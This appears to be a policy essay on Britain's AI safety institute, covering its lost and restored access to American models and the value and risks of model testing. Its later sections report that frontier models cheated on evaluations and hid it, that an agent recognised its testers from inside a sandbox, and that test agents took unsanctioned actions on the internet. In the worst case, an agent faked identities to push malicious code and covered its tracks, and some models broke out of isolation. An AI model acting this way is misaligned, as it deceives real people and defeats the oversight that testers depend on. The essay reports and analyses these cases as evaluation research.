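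The wider forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. At its first meeting, led by the United States, members agreed to share test results and tools "as appropriate". The network has since run joint tests of AI agents, and in July 2026 it met in Seoul to continue work on common testing practices. UK AISI's most widely used contribution is probably its Inspect software, which several other national institutes already use, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

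Dividing the testing between institutes can be worth much more than repeating it. In the release example, one test is worth 54.5 units if the developer heeds it. If a second institute ran an equally good, independent test on the same model, and the developer delayed after an alarm from either, the two tests together would be worth 55.95. The second test would add only 1.45, while using it on a different model would add another 54.5.

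A second institute's test results are worth more when the institutes aren't sure how accurate their tests are, especially if the second institute uses different methods. If every institute runs the same software in the same way, they may all miss the same flaw. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns of this "monoculture" and argues that institutes should still duplicate some work.

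Thurnherr mainly discusses what information the British and American institutes should share with the rest of the network. She argues that they should share information by default if it contains no company secrets and a leak could not help someone build more capable models or misuse existing ones.

| Thurnherr's advice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons on running an institute, testing standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
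| Decide case by case | Test results once a model is out, forecasts and risk estimates, detailed testing methods, unfinished research |
| Keep from the network, though perhaps share with a trusted ally | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyberattacks on developers, model weights |

The arguments for sharing information are that it helps countries agree on standards, builds trust and avoids duplicated work. An argument for caution is that companies may stop cooperating if they can't trust an institute with their secrets.

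Thurnherr's advice seems sensible, but it leaves Britain with little to bargain with. Britain can give away what it made itself, such as Inspect, but Thurnherr would have it withhold early results on American models, which other countries can't easily get. Britain can share those results only if the companies trust it and, as became clear in the autumn, only if Washington lets it see the models.

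The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. By the end of that year they had tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together before release. Their published joint test in 2026, of the open-weight Kimi K3, did not involve such access.

### The hold on British access

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August | The Financial Times reports that the Cabinet Office has ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models |
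| 1 September | Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners, without giving it to UK AISI |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House has asked both companies to hold new models back from British testers until American agencies have reviewed them |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its request |
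| 12 October | Narayan says UK AISI is testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon |

Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It gave no public reason. Some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that Washington had asked Anthropic to leave the institute out, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a summary of the Financial Times report by the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad.

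LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later stated as fact that the American request had led Anthropic to withhold the model. That is plausible, though Bloomberg still reported that the company had given no explanation. UK AISI doesn't seem to have been singled out. The Indian Express reported that, in a September letter, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

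The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request to both companies. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), a senior American official told Politico that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". Yet UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release three weeks earlier. The official's claim and the early British test could both be true if American agencies had finished with Astra first. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, which called it a change of policy in a report carried by Business Standard.

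The news was awkward for Burnham, who had met Trump in New York two days before and had spent the week presenting Britain as an "honest broker" on AI, with the institute in a leading role. His officials played down the effect. Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 40 days before the reversal, and Narayan didn't say whether the institute had since received it. In the release example, an institute that could test a model only as a customer, once it was on general sale, would keep at most the 6 units of value that come through hospitals and lose the 10.9 that come through the developer's decision. Anthropic hadn't put Mythos 5.1 on general sale, so the institute didn't have that option.

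### Why did Washington change its mind?

The episode could show only that the US government controls the information, since it needed no law or formal order, just a request. Britain had a signed agreement from 2024, the best-funded institute in the world and a Prime Minister who had just met the President, and none of these prevented the request. Narayan seemed to accept this even as he announced the good news. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes him as saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

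The reversal could also show that British testing had some value to Washington. The request lasted less than three weeks after it became public, and the Telegraph reported that the White House dropped it after Narayan lobbied against it. The American institute has a far smaller budget than the British one, so a second team is clearly useful to it. Companies also value the work. During the week of the reversal, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called Britain the best nation to lead on global regulation of AI, although Microsoft had signed a partnership with the institute in May. UK AISI also seems to have kept its access, since it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn.

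None of this establishes why the White House changed its mind. It did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the reversal, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Officials had wanted the models held back only until the American review finished, which may simply have happened. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had announced that developers must report security incidents, so the administration may also have been softening towards safety work in general. Narayan himself credited a recent summit with King Charles III that had brought ministers and technology executives together, a diplomatic advantage unrelated to skill at testing models.

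Suppose the reversal had an 80% chance of happening if Washington valued British testing and a 40% chance if it didn't. Someone who thought both possibilities equally likely beforehand should now be 67% confident that Washington valued it. But the reversal doesn't show how much Washington valued it, because letting Britain test models that American agencies had already reviewed would be very little burden, and even a small benefit would justify it.

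The evidence for American control is much better than the evidence for the value of British expertise. Officials from two governments confirmed the request, while the value of the expertise is inferred from a decision that nobody in Washington has explained. The two claims can both be true, because in Nash's model the United States could lose something by walking away and still have by far the stronger fallback. Better evidence of the expertise's value would be an American agency asking for British results, or access that survives a serious disagreement between the two governments.

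### Living with dependence on foreign models

In July a team from Oxford told MPs that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced AI. They reported that the country hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only around 0.1%, because foreign cloud companies own and run most of the rest. They recommended that Britain control the computers its critical services need, and that it build advanced AI with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, in a consortium like CERN or Airbus (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026).

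A successful consortium would give every member a better fallback if talks failed, which improves a bargain in Nash's model. It would also be slow and expensive. Airbus, founded in 1970, took about three decades to deliver as many aircraft as Boeing. Britain's own plans are much smaller. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the Lords in June that the government was investing £1.6 billion in sovereign AI, with £500 million for British AI firms and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan. That might support useful companies, but the Oxford researchers doubt that any middle power could reach the frontier alone.

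*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June paper by Louise Marie Hurel of the defence research institute RUSI, focuses more on the rules for access. Hurel contrasts the EU's published law with the secret threshold in Executive Order 14409. She wants governments and companies to agree on what "access" means, publish what triggers a review, and allow decisions to be challenged. She acknowledges that governments can impose restrictions faster than standards can be written, and suggests starting with a minimum set of disclosures.

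Her case also includes a reason for Washington to be careful. Countries that fear losing American models overnight may turn to open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme has already built on Alibaba's Qwen. If so, shutting out allies would hurt the United States, and Britain has some bargaining power that doesn't come from its institute.

Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. A treaty would be better than a company's goodwill, but the institutes already promised to share access in their 2024 agreement. A new promise would hold only if Washington stood to lose something by breaking it, such as British results that it used and couldn't easily replace.

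Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest putting more effort into work that doesn't depend on early access, including Inspect, research on verifying AI agreements, and ways to trace which AI agent did what. This would give Britain things to offer that Washington can't withhold. They also warn against overstretching the institute's technical staff.

### The 2027 G20

Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham hopes its members will sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at a summit that November. His four proposed guardrails are that people stay in control of AI and can step in, developers are open with governments and the public, independent experts oversee the technology, and it stays out of the hands of "bad actors". Trump has called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme". The G20 works by consensus, so he could block the compact or have most of it removed.

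Suppose an agreement would be worth a combined 100 to Britain and the United States. Without one, Britain gets 0 and the United States gets 40, because it has most of the leading developers. The effect of a new finding by UK AISI on Britain's bargaining position would depend on which country it showed to be in danger.

| What the finding shows about having no agreement | Britain's fallback | US fallback | Britain's share | Joint gain from agreeing |
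|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| It would be worse for the United States | 0 | 10 | 45 | 90 |
| It would be equally worse for both | −20 | 20 | 30 | 100 |
| It would be worse for Britain alone | −20 | 40 | 20 | 80 |

A finding that Britain and the United States are in equal danger gives both more reason to agree, but it doesn't get Britain better terms. Most of the institute's findings are like this, since a model that can break into a simulated British company could presumably break into a real American one. AI-assisted attacks have also hit the Canadian government and the European Commission, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, so Canada and the EU have reason to listen too. But evidence that Britain is especially exposed weakens its position by showing how badly it needs a deal.

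The table assumes that Washington believes the finding. Washington can check the finding because it has the models and its own testers, but the President may still not accept the result.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower, but its dependence on the United States weakens that claim. A Chinese official could point out that the institute needs Washington's consent to test the best American models early, and that it and the American institute jointly published the finding that Kimi K3 trailed those models. UK AISI would look more neutral if it tested every country's models on the same terms and published its methods.

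An institute would also have to check whether countries and companies were keeping to the compact, which would be easier for some guardrails than others. UK AISI can test how well a released model resists misuse. An outsider would find it much harder to establish whether a company's staff could stop an AI system that went wrong during internal research. Checking that would take a right to inspect the companies, which Britain would have to persuade the United States to accept.

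## Can testing mislead, or do harm?

According to Good's theorem, someone who decides alone never expects to do worse by getting free information. The proof requires that person to interpret the evidence correctly, to get it without disturbing anything, and to be the only one who reacts to it. AI testing sometimes breaks these conditions, and a test can then have negative value. Users can trust a test more than they should, an AI agent can do damage during a test, and a published result can help an attacker.

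### Trusting a poor test

In the release example, suppose the chance of a serious flaw is 20% instead of 10%. The expected loss is 200 if the developer releases the model and still 150 if it delays, so it should delay. A test that catches 80% of flaws and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models cuts the expected loss from 150 to 76, so it is worth 74.

Suppose the test really catches only 30% of flaws and nobody knows this. When it finds nothing, the developer thinks the chance of a flaw has fallen to 5% and releases the model. The true chance is 16%, just above the 15% threshold for delay. Out of 1,000 such models, the developer delays 140, which costs 21,000 units, and releases another 140 with the flaw, which costs 140,000. The average cost is 161 units per model, compared with 150 for delaying every model without testing, so the test is worth −11 units per model.

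This example violates the condition that the developer reads the evidence correctly. If the developer had known about the 30%, it would have delayed even after a clean result, and the test would have had zero value.

| Chance of a flaw before testing | Choice without the test | Value if the test catches 80% of flaws, as everyone believes | Value if it really catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Release | 54.5 | 12 |
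| 20% | Delay | 74 | −11 |
| 30% | Delay | 43.5 | −84 |
| 40% | Delay | 13 | −157 |
| 60% | Delay | 0 | 0 |

False reassurance does little harm when the developer was going to release the model anyway, because the flawed models that the test misses would have been released without it, and the test still catches a few. If the developer would otherwise have waited, every flawed release is a result of the test. The damage then grows with the chance of a flaw until that chance reaches 60%, when even a clean result from a test that everyone trusts wouldn't persuade the developer to release.

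In Britain and the United States, developers usually plan to release their models, so an institute that misses a flaw rarely makes matters much worse. A miss would do more harm when a developer or government is withholding or restricting a model. In April Anthropic was keeping Mythos Preview from the public, and in June the US Commerce Department was restricting Fable 5. A wrongly reassuring test could have ended either precaution too soon. If Parliament creates a regulator that holds models back until they pass a test, UK AISI's findings will become more valuable and its mistakes more harmful.

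UK AISI guards against false reassurance by refusing to call any system safe, but readers can still take comfort from its other statements. In December 2025, DSIT announced that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, but added that early signs of autonomy needed tracking. Seven months later, agents in the institute's own tests tried to deceive strangers on the internet. The December statement may have been true of the models that existed then, but it was a poor guide to later ones.

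### How accurate are the tests?

Nobody has published a figure like 80% or 30% for an institute's tests, but there is evidence of errors in both directions.

Small computing budgets make models look weaker than they are. An AI agent uses computing power at each step of a task, and testers usually cap the total. An agent that reaches the cap counts as having failed, though an attacker with more money could let it continue. Early in 2026, UK AISI and the testing company Irregular found that larger budgets raised success rates on hacking tasks. That summer, AISI reported that raising the cap also changes how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. Its estimate that cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, which ministers quoted to business leaders in April, may therefore depend partly on the budget it chose.

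Testing with too few attempts can also miss an ability. Mythos Preview finished the institute's 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. At that success rate, a single attempt would miss the ability 70% of the time, three attempts 34% of the time, and ten attempts about 3% of the time. The institute has released a tool, optstop, that keeps a test running while the result is still uncertain and stops it once the estimate is precise enough.

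Repeating a poor test can make it worth running. If the developer in the 20% example runs the test that catches 30% of flaws three times and delays after any alarm, it catches 66% of flaws and raises a false alarm on 27% of sound models. The value rises from −11 to 29. But this works only if each run has an independent chance of finding the flaw. If all three runs miss it because the budget is too small, the repeats don't help.

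Cheating can make models look stronger than they are. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines it as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut to a goal, such as looking up the answer online. All five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried it. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, and concluded that training methods matter a good deal.

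Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable, because the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often left it out of their written reasoning. UK AISI uses a second AI model to look for cheating, and its staff read the records themselves before it publishes any result on capabilities. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated a published result. That claim is reasonable for the kinds of cheating its staff know how to recognise, but they could have missed other kinds.

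NIST reported that CAISI searched the records of its old tests and found models that had cheated successfully, in some cases by finding published solutions to the exercises. Cheating also significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A run in which a model cheats is weak evidence that it is good at hacking, but good evidence that it will ignore limits, which may be more useful to know.

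Models can also work out that they are being tested. In April, an agent identified UK AISI from inside a sandbox despite the institute's countermeasures, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that behaves better when it expects testers would make the results too reassuring, while one that misbehaves because it thinks the situation isn't real could make them too alarming.

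One way to find out how much a test misses is to plant a problem on purpose. UK AISI did this in an exercise called an auditing game, which compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Planted problems may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the resulting figure would be rough but still useful. Suppose users know that a test is equally likely to catch 80% of flaws or 30%. In the 20% example, the test is then worth 31.5, the average of 74 and −11, so they should act on its result. They should ignore a clean result only if they are more than about 87% sure that the test catches only 30% of flaws.

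The institutes have been reporting uncertainty since their early tests. The study of OpenAI's o1 that US AISI (2024) published jointly with its British counterpart has separate sections on presenting uncertainty and reviewing the records of each run. Error bars reflect chance variation across a small number of attempts, but they don't show whether the budget was too small or the model had recognised the test. An institute has to state those doubts in words, as UK AISI did when it said it couldn't tell how Mythos Preview would do against well-defended networks.

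### When the test does the damage

In a film that Skyrms cites, Costello tests a match by lighting it, which leaves it useless. Testing an AI agent's hacking skills can also have effects outside the test if the agent can reach the internet.

AI agents can act outside the test environment, as UK AISI learned between 25 and 28 July 2026 while comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them. It had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and left internet access open so that the agents could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs.

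| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures don't give a reliable rate for either model. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and files that it had left in public.

In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on somebody being alert.

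Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, or told them not to. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, though agents misbehaved in runs without this fault too.

An institute, like a developer, can fail to act on its own findings. Four days before the incident began, the institute published a post on cheating that described a similar case, in which an agent facing an impossible task ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's own systems. The institute responded by making those systems more secure, but it did not stop agents in this kind of test from reaching other people's systems. It later admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

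The institute responded quickly once it noticed. On 28 July its security staff saw unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and within about an hour they had stopped the runs and isolated the machines involved. The institute told GitHub, the platform where most of this happened, before it went public. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) dates the public disclosure to 4 August.

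Private testing has caused similar accidents. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs over the summer and found three in which its models had reached real systems, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. In a test of an OpenAI model, a fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, which the model attacked. Irregular, which ran that test, traced its customers' disclosed incidents to a single fault in one of its scenarios. Anthropic has since counted four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner, and has given METR wide access to investigate them.

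Accidents reduce a test's value just as running costs do. Suppose a test has a 2% chance of causing an accident that does 1,000 units of damage, so the expected damage is 20. If the developer always heeds the result, as in the original release example, the test is still worth 34.5. If the developer heeds the result only 20% of the time and half the hospitals heed it, the accident risk lowers the test's value from 16.9 to −3.1. An institute that people often ignore therefore has to be more careful than a regulator running the same test, because its test brings less benefit to offset the risk.

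The obvious precaution is to cut off internet access, which also removes one way of cheating but makes the test less like a real attack. Suppose a fully simulated outside world lowers the share of flaws the test catches from 80% to 70%. In the original example, the value falls from 54.5 to 46. Losing 8.5 to avoid 20 in expected damage is worthwhile, and UK AISI made a similar trade-off when it tested GPT-6 Astra in simulation.

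The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that the institute, with the National Cyber Security Centre's help, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and changed how it designs them. Most testing then resumed. Staff must now justify internet access in each case, and additional checks are meant to catch tasks that an agent can't solve in the intended way.

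American agencies asked for much the same on 16 October in ten voluntary practices for developers and testers, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices include a strict list of permitted connections and a rule that testing should start or resume only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

No environment is completely secure. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on a stored copy of the web, but it says complete isolation isn't feasible because some monitoring and testing need outside connections. When it told its strongest models to break out, some of them did, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. OpenAI then contributed fixes to the open-source software that had let them out, so the test improved other people's security as well as its own.

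UK AISI also tried to find out why the July attack happened. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. According to the Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the rate of attacks didn't fall when the researchers rewrote the summary the model was working from to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

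All of the model's mistakes were in taking real people for simulated ones. This suggests that "it's only a simulation" was often an excuse for continuing with the task. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as fake. That makes the institute's finding about GPT-6 Astra harder to dismiss, although Astra really was in a simulation.

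Anthropic separately replayed the incident from one point in the record. Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13% (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. That may be true, but the incident gave both Anthropic and the institute a much clearer picture of a fault that could matter in ordinary use. Simulations could have revealed the fault at less risk to strangers.

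### Who else learns the result

Good's theorem applies to one person acting alone. But when an institute publishes a finding, attackers and rival developers learn it too, and how they use it can leave everyone else worse off.

The clearest risk is publishing a flaw that nobody has fixed. Suppose an unfixed flaw causes 2 units of harm a week, and publishing a working way to exploit it raises that to 10. If the developer needs three weeks to repair it, immediate publication causes an extra 24 units of harm. In the release example, warning the hospitals was worth 6 units, so a full report would do four times as much harm as good. Publishing the severity at once and the method after the repair would warn the hospitals without causing the extra attacks.

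UK AISI already does something like this when it reports weaknesses to developers. In 2025 it worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on how far the software industry's rules for disclosing flaws could apply to AI safeguards. As a similar precaution, The New York Times did not name the chatbot that supplied the anthrax recipe in its article.

Delaying publication until a flaw is repaired works only if someone can repair it. In October AISI reported that developers of open-weight protein models can effectively filter dangerous material out of the training data, but that the protection may not last. Developers can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. A government deciding whether to rely on such filters needs to know this, but the same information could help someone trying to get around them. Publishing the general conclusion and withholding the details seems right here,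 because a policy that relied on the filters alone could fail badly.

The evidence that published findings spur rivals is weaker. Other companies can learn from a high score what is possible and how far behind they are. But in spring 2026, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks only weeks after the institute published the result for Mythos Preview. OpenAI could hardly have trained a new model in response so quickly. Developers also advertise their own scores, so companies rarely need an institute's results to learn that they are behind.

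Even a small effect would matter, though. If publishing a result raised the chance of a 1,000-unit loss elsewhere by 0.6 percentage points, the added expected loss would cancel the 6 units that the hospitals gain. Publishing could equally lower that chance, since a rival that reads about a dangerous behaviour may look for it in its own models. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in other companies' models, so their report gives several developers something to check.

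Secrecy also does harm. The White House's halt to CAISI's public reports makes false reassurance more likely, because without outside checks people can go on believing that a test catches 80% of flaws when it catches only 30%. Disclosure helped the testers themselves in the summer's accidents. Irregular's customers had reported what looked like separate failures, and it took an investigation to show that they had one cause. *SC Media* recommends that testers record the exact set-up of every run, so that when someone finds a fault months later they can tell which other results it affects. Under the ten American practices, developers and testers should share details of their own incidents with the public as early as feasible.

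Publishing a test's questions can also ruin it, because a developer may train a model on them, and the model then scores well without having the general ability. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI and the American centre wrote 600 chemistry questions, called DualChem, and kept them private for this reason. Scale's researchers still published the results for around 30 models. The best model answered about 67% of the questions correctly, and models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway.

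For most tests, an institute can keep the questions secret and still publish the budget, the number of attempts, the safeguards it switched off and its estimate of what it missed. Outsiders could then judge how much to trust a result. They couldn't repeat the test exactly, but another government's institute with access to the questions could do so for them.
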